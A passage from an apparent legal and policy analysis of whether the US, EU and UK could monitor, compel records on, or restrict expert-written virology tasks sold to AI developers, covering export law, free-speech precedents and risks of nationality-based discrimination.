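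The rule could cover some of the identity details and interview videos that Mercor holds if a Chinese customer obtained them in bulk. It therefore protects information about the experts better than it controls their expertise.

The section also excludes "informational materials", a category from the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using emergency trade powers to block imports or exports of things like books, films and news. Dagher limits the proposed rule to made-to-order data partly to avoid this exemption. Regulators have long similarly held that the exemption protects only works that were already complete when the parties made the deal.

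Under that interpretation, the government could restrict a Chinese developer's order for new virology tasks, but it might not be able to stop the vendor from selling a finished set of identical tasks. The Justice Department tries to close this gap with a rule that treats technical and functional data as outside the exemption. A vendor could argue that an expert's written explanation is both technical and expressive. Courts have sometimes read the exemption broadly, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

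None of this would help with domestic orders. The emergency powers deal with threats from abroad, so a president could not use them simply to stop Mercor from selling tasks to OpenAI.

### Free speech and technical knowledge

The closest precedents on technical speech come from the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that his code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The decision is still often cited, but because it was withdrawn, it is not binding.

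Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, won a more lasting ruling in 2000, when the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional, because the government could still try to show that they served an important interest without restricting more speech than necessary.

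A virologist's answer is usually written in ordinary English, so it is more clearly speech than a computer program is. Being paid for the answer does not remove its First Amendment protection. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing, and described creating and sharing information as speech. A law that barred experts from writing about particular viruses for AI companies would restrict speech because of its subject, so the government would need a very strong justification.

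Preventing a pandemic is about as strong a justification as a government could have, but the law would have to be narrow. A ban on complete, working instructions for making a pandemic virus more dangerous might survive a court challenge, but a ban on all virology tasks probably would not, because it would also stop safeguard work. The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept limits on speech that helps foreign enemies. In 2010 it upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, even on peaceful activities.

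A law would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it regulated what a developer does with the tasks. Congress could require a developer to test a model for weapons capabilities before and after training it on certain biological tasks, or to store those tasks securely. The virologist could still write what she liked. A developer might argue that training a model is a form of speech, but these requirements would not stop anyone from publishing an idea.

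A reporting duty also compels speech, since the vendor must give the government information. A duty to file a short factual report that only the agency sees would be easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion on how dangerous a project is. The form should therefore ask for the number of tasks and the customer's stated purpose, but not the vendor's view of the customer's motives.

European and British courts also protect expression, but they allow restrictions that are necessary and proportionate for national security or public safety, so governments there would have more freedom to impose a narrow ban. Their export rules already cover some technical knowledge and assistance related to weapons of mass destruction.

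### Nationality as a warning sign

After the China Initiative, a monitor that treated Chinese virologists as more suspicious than others would face an obvious legal challenge. The federal government may constitutionally distinguish between citizens and foreigners in some immigration and security matters, but it needs an exceptionally strong reason to treat people differently because of race or ancestry. ODNI's framework also forbids intelligence agencies to use purchased data to disadvantage people because of ethnicity, race or religion, but it does not list nationality, so the data could still be misused on that basis.

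Vendors could discriminate too, perhaps by turning away Chinese experts to avoid attention. A civil rights law from 1866 bars racial discrimination in private contracts, so it can protect contractors as well as employees. Immigration law also forbids many employers from rejecting authorised workers because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires them to. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of discriminating against non-citizens through its export control checks.

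Requiring applicants to be US persons, as Mercor's $105-an-hour biologist notice does, is legally safer than requiring citizenship, because permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum also count as US persons. British equality law treats nationality as part of race. EU law prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin, but gives people from outside the EU less protection against different treatment based on nationality alone.

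### What each government would need

| Act | Place | Who may do it now | New law it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading notices | US | Anyone, if they stay logged out and respect technical barriers; agencies must also follow privacy rules | None, unless an agency wants files on named experts |
| | EU | Anyone, with care over copying whole databases; naming experts requires a legal basis | A specific basis for a public body to profile experts |
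| | UK | Much the same as the EU | Much the same as the EU |
| Compelling records | US | The Federal Trade Commission, for occasional studies; the president might revive the 2023 duty on developers | A duty on vendors and developers to report listed subjects, with court review and confidentiality |
| | EU | The AI Office, from developers that offer models in the EU | An extension to data vendors |
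| | UK | Nobody, as a routine matter | A reporting duty and an agency with power to enforce it |
| Restricting the work | US | Export licensing agencies, for controlled information going to foreigners; nuclear weapons design has its own rules | An order or statute for foreign sales; a very narrow statute for domestic work |
| | EU | National export licensing authorities, for controlled knowledge leaving the EU and some weapons-related help | A narrow ban that courts would accept as proportionate |
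| | UK | The government, through similar export licensing | A similarly narrow ban |
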